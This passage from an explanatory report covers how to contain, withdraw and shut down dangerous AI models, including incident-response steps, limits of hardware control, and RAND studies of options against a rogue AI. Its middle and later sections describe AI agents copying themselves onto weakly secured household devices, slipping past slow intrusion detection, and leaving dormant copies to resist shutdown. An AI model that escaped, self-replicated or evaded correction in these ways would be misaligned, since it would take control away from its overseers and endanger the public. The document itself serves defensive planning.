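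A third reply is that decentralised training may not reach frontier scale soon. Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that they will do so this decade, because volunteers would need an enormous number of chips. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains, but Pluralis has an interest in that conclusion because it builds these systems, and volunteers would still need to obtain the chips.

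Hardware control probably still works against secret training at the frontier, which costs billions. It looks weak against training runs of 10²⁴ operations, which is close to what some strong open-weight models needed. A person who wants to misuse a published model does not have to train one.

### Keeping part of the model in a secured centre

A developer could also divide a closed model so that outsiders never hold all of it. The customer's machine would run most of the layers, and a secured centre would run the rest. For each token, the customer's machine would send its intermediate numbers to the centre and wait for the result. The customer's layers would not work without the centre, which could check the customer's identity, count the tokens and stop serving anyone who broke the rules.

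Delay is the first limit. If each token needs one round trip of 100 milliseconds, the model can produce at most ten tokens a second for one conversation, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 33 minutes. If the developer spreads the secured layers through the model so that each token needs five trips, the same reasoning takes nearly three hours. The customer also cannot use the model when the connection fails.

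Bandwidth is the second constraint. At 16 KB a token, a 100,000-token document becomes 1.6 GB of intermediate numbers. Uploading them takes more than three and a half minutes at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home speed. Compression like Orion's would cut this to a few seconds, but Macrocosmos built that compression into the model before training.

The traffic also weakens the centre's own defences. A hosted service sends out about four bytes per token, and the split service would send about 4,000 times as many. A centre that handled a million tokens per second would need an egress limit of at least 16 GB/s, and at that rate a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in about a minute.

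A customer can record the secured layers' inputs and outputs and use them to train a replacement for those layers. This is probably easier when the secured part is smaller. If the developer secures a large part of the model, the data centre does most of the computation, and ordinary hosted access would be simpler.

Decentralised networks use a related design without the secured centre. In *Agora*, each machine holds only some of the layers, so no participant has the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends this design to prevent participants from assembling a usable copy. This protects the contributors' investment but leaves nobody with the authority to refuse a user.

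### Which models hardware control can reach

For a downloaded model, the force of hardware control depends on its size and on how many copies someone wants to run.

| Model size | One private copy | Thousands of sessions at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None; a laptop is enough | Very little, since many ordinary computers can share the work |
| 70 billion | Almost none; a good workstation is enough | Some, if the user rents data-centre chips |
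| 405 billion | Some, if the user rents | Considerable |
| 1 trillion | Some, if the user rents | Considerable |

Even in the lower rows, an owner can run the model slowly without AI chips by loading it into a server's ordinary memory and using the main processor.

Identity checks and workload records are most useful against an attacker who rents many servers at once. According to Cruz, a server with eight B200 chips rents for about $50 an hour. That is $1,200 a day, an ordinary bill for a small company. If each server handles 100 sessions, an attacker who wants to run 10,000 agents at once needs 100 servers and pays $120,000 a day. A cloud company has good reason to find out who such a customer is, and it can switch the machines off.

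Extending control to the top rows would mean restricting ordinary computers. Ansari cites a finding that small models can also be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

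## Withdrawing a model and responding to loss of control

A developer may discover after release that a model is dangerous, and an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. The operator can stop a model within minutes if it runs in a data centre, but if it runs on thousands of strangers' machines, the developer can do little more than ask the owners to stop using it.

### Six steps and who can take them

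An organisation that responds to a dangerous model or agent has six things to do:

1. Detect the problem. Someone notices harm, or a warning sign such as a payment that nobody approved.
2. Confirm it. Engineers reproduce the fault on an isolated copy and work out which versions have it.
3. Stop the spread. The operator blocks requests, isolates machines and halts downloads, and saves the logs before anything overwrites them.
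4. Remove the cause. This may mean replacing the model, closing the hole an attacker used, cancelling credentials and deleting whatever an agent left behind.
5. Restore service, preferably in a limited mode at first.
6. Report to customers and the authorities.

The first five steps follow *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which adapted them from NIST's cycle for computer-security incidents. In practice the steps overlap. An operator can pause a model before anyone has confirmed the fault, because a pause is easy to reverse. Reporting can't wait until the end, because New York's 72-hour deadline may pass while engineers are still looking for the cause.

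An operator must remove the cause before reconnecting its machines. Gruetzemacher warns that if it reconnects them first, the danger returns to nearly its original level.

| Step | Developer's data centre or cloud | Closed weights on a customer's hardware | Downloaded open weights | Model split among many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The company that runs inference | The customer, or a monitor in the protected area | Each owner, and outside services that the agent uses | The owner of the machine that takes in the text |
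| Confirm | The developer, with the logs | The developer, if the customer shares its logs | Anyone with a copy | Anyone, if the weights are open |
| Stop the spread | The company that runs inference | The customer at once; the developer when the lease ends | Each owner; hosting sites, for new downloads | Each owner, for one machine |
| Remove the cause | The developer | The developer supplies a new version; at an offline site, the customer installs it | Each owner who chooses to | Enough owners to replace the faulty layers |
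| Restore service | The company that runs inference | The customer, once the new version has a key | Each owner | The owners who remain |
| Report | The developer, and the cloud company to its customers | The customer to the developer, which tells the regulator | Often nobody | Often nobody |

When a closed-weight model runs on a customer's hardware, the developer has the expertise to confirm a fault but the customer has the logs. The contract should set a deadline for the customer to hand them over. Otherwise, lawyers may spend the first day after a warning arguing about access.

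### What each method of withdrawal leaves behind

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | New requests from those accounts, within minutes | Answers already given, programs that an agent left running, and users who return under another name |
| Letting leases lapse | Protected copies, once their current permission ends | Copies that someone extracted, and offline sites until their leases end |
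| Pushing a replacement | The fault, on each machine that installs it | The old file, wherever an owner kept it |
| Asking hosting sites to delete files | New downloads from those sites | Every saved copy, and copies reposted under other names |
| Disconnecting hosts | Remote use, and an agent's actions elsewhere | The model, which still works for anyone at the machine |

Replacing a faulty model causes customers the least trouble, so they are more likely to accept it. But retraining and testing a model can take weeks. A developer that keeps the previous version ready can switch customers to it in minutes, though this only helps if that version does not have the same fault. The developer should also stop approving the faulty version, because otherwise customers who prefer it can keep using it.

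Disconnecting a host can make it harder to repair, because a machine with no connection cannot download a replacement or receive a command to delete an agent. An operator that controls the network can block every connection except the one to the update server. An internet provider can usually only disconnect the whole household, and doing so because of one faulty device would also cut off the household's telephone and the internet access its members need for work.

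### Why a recall of downloaded weights reaches so few people

The developer has no list of the people who downloaded its model. A hosting site may have a record of which accounts downloaded the file, but not of who received copies from them. A recall therefore affects only people who have not yet downloaded the model and people with copies who hear the warning and choose to act on it.

The warning is a risk, because attackers can learn from it that the remaining copies are worth having. The developer can identify the affected files by their fingerprints and describe the danger in general terms, while withholding the prompt that triggers it. Withholding the prompt only delays its discovery, since other people will probably find it once they know it exists.

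Developers can have more success withdrawing an open-weight model from companies that run it for others, because each company can replace the model for all its customers at once. Contacting a few dozen of these companies could protect many thousands of users. Developers can also warn the likely victims. If a model is unusually good at exploiting a particular program, fixing that program protects its users even from people who keep using the model.

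### One flaw after an hour, a day and a month

Suppose a developer runs a model in one cloud and has installed it at 200 customer sites, 20 of which are offline. It has also published a smaller version, which people have downloaded 50,000 times. A researcher reports a short phrase that makes every version write working attacks on hospital equipment. Leases last 24 hours at the connected sites and 30 days at the offline sites, and every site renews its lease when it expires.

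| Where the model runs | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud | Stopped for everyone, or switched to the previous version | The same, while engineers search the logs for the phrase | A tested replacement is running |
| 180 connected sites | Seven or eight leases have lapsed; other sites stop only if their staff switch the model off | All 180 have stopped | Sites that want the replacement have it |
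| 20 offline sites | Only those whose staff answer the telephone and agree to stop | The same, plus perhaps one lapsed lease | All 20 have stopped, if their clocks are honest |
| Downloaded copies | The official download page is closed | The main hosting sites have removed the copies they can find | Cooperative owners have replaced theirs; the rest continue |

Among the installations that the developer can still stop, the offline sites account for most of the remaining running time, although they are only a tenth of the sites. The 180 connected sites run for 12 more hours on average, or 90 site-days in total, while the 20 offline sites run for 15 more days on average, or 300 site-days. The developer should therefore telephone the offline sites first, because it can reach their staff even though it cannot reach the model. If 15 of them switch the model off on the first day, the total falls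 from 390 site-days to about 180.

The downloaded copies will outlast all of these. If we guess that owners would replace a fifth of them within a month, 40,000 would remain. Many of those files probably sit unused on a disk, but the developer cannot tell which.

During the first hour, the developer needs someone on duty who can reproduce the fault and has the authority to stop a product that earns money. The developer also needs a current phone list for the 200 sites. Hospital customers need the fallback model described earlier, or their staff may reasonably refuse to switch off a system that patients depend on.

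On the first day, the developer should also suspend routine deletion of its logs so that, during a month-long investigation, it keeps the records of anyone who used the phrase before the researcher reported it. Customers have to search their own logs.

### Systems that copy themselves to new hosts

All of this assumes that only people make new copies. An agent that could break into other machines and install itself there would add hosts while defenders were still counting the existing ones.

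*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) found that the five frontier models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the component tasks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and that small models might be months away from doing it on cheap household devices.

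There are good reasons to doubt that such a system would spread far today. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on self-replication speculative. It reviewed two conflicting studies from 2025, neither of which showed a system copying itself repeatedly against realistic obstacles. The 2026 experiments went further, but they made the task easier. Anthropic removed some security steps from its simplified tests, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

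Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used deliberately weak targets with none of a company's usual defences and told the agent which machine to attack. They did not test whether an agent could find machines that are both easy to break into and able to run the model, which they think would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Still, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models on the same task rose from 6 to 81 per cent between versions released nine months apart. Those models copied an open-weight model's files, not their own weights.

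Size is another obstacle. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied was about 119 GB, which would take about 13 hours to upload from a home connection at 20 Mbit/s. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks the most powerful models could not feasibly spread this way because they need so much hardware. But an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 GB would upload in less than half an hour at the same speed.

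An agent may not need to copy any weights to replicate. *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent like OpenClaw is defined by a few small text files and uses a model that runs elsewhere. Those files are easy to copy, but the copies still depend on an outside model, so a provider that recognises them can stop them by refusing their requests, at least until they find another provider.

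Air and colleagues' models also needed data-centre chips, which few internet-reachable servers have. Zhou and Freeman argue that small models could instead spread across poorly secured household devices. They expect this to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double.

Critics also expect large transfers to attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median time for a business to notice an intrusion was ten days, according to a security company's 2024 report. A household with an infected television box would probably take much longer to notice.

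None of these experiments shows that a model would try to spread without being told to. Air and colleagues instructed theirs to do so, and they note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. A criminal could give the same instruction, so this is only partly reassuring. The evidence gives more reason to prepare for a self-copying system that a person releases on purpose than to expect one to escape on its own.

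Defenders would have to respond quickly even if the model copied itself slowly. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months, unless vulnerable machines ran out. Defenders would have to clean half the infected machines every three days to keep the number level. The Conficker clean-up took about a year and a half to halve infections in the median country.

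Cleaning machines one by one would fail unless defenders also slowed the AI system's copying to new machines. They can do this by repairing the flaw that lets it in, blocking the accounts and download sites it uses, and asking internet providers to filter its traffic.

### Automatic cut-offs and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework is for much worse incidents than the flaw in the worked example. It uses the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useful only if control can be regained. Gruetzemacher would use preparation to keep the number of impossible cases as low as possible, for example by giving power stations a physical shutdown that no software can override.

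Control can be lost by accident, without any system trying to escape. For example, many agents may react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance that can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in this way, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. Breaking the connection stops the harm in these accidents because no system is trying to restore it.

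In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists. It may adapt to each measure or wait for defenders to relax. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that officials escalate, authorising increasingly severe measures and keeping each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Accidental: automatic cut-offs | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
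| 0: no significant restriction on infrastructure | Shutdown switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

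A measure should be used only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. This makes automatic cut-offs attractive in Class 0, where a false alarm might interrupt a company's service for ten minutes. In Class 2, a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable, although the framework lists some for that class.

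A circuit-breaker should also fail safe, so that if someone tampers with it the system disconnects. Leases already work this way.

The distinction is easiest to apply after an investigation, but operators have to respond before then, when a swarm of agents that has run out of control by accident may look just like one that is resisting. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges that recognising the difference in practice needs more work. A sensible compromise is to let automatic cut-offs act first in either case, then require a person to rule out an adversary before anyone resets the cut-offs.

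Another weakness is that the Class 1 measures assume an AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can find and control, which may not be true of one that runs on household devices. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on such devices and restart once the restrictions end. Keeping the restrictions in place would prevent that, but a country could not leave its networks disconnected for long. The framework also contains little about how governments would cooperate, although copies would almost certainly cross borders.

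### Three extreme options and their limits

If all this failed, a government might consider measures with worldwide reach. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

The first is an electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless metal building, similar to many data centres, would weaken the field inside it tenfold. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can find out how much equipment would fail. The attack might harm people's ability to respond more than it harmed the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the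 start of a war.

The second option is to shut down the internet. One way is to stop the large network companies from directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. American organisations operate most of these servers, but saved records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible, because the world has more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate the work.

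The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for the system and delete it. Both are speculative, and either could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The study deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These are much better options when the authorities know where the system is running, another reason to keep the most dangerous models in a few known places.

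### What RAND's crisis exercise found missing

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with different participants each time. The participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

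The participants' main difficulty was deciding whether they were responding to an attack by China or to an escaped AI. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was an AI. They could not do both, and a wrong guess might have made the right response impossible later.

They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is among the easiest of these to reverse, so officials can do it while they are still investigating.

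Participants in every run wanted to shut down particular systems and leave the rest working, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. It would need to know which systems were in use and who made them, and many manufacturers are abroad. Some participants suggested physical switches, since an attacker who controls a machine's software could make it ignore a remote command.

They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up in advance. They disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, which some feared would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

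The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, the agents also spread worldwide within a week, much faster than Zhou and Freeman's estimate for small models suggests.

One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they planned to use to coordinate. An organisation that runs AI can prepare for a smaller version of this problem fairly cheaply by keeping printed contact details and shutdown instructions at each site, agreeing in advance how staff will recognise a genuine order to stop, and practising the shutdown without its normal network.
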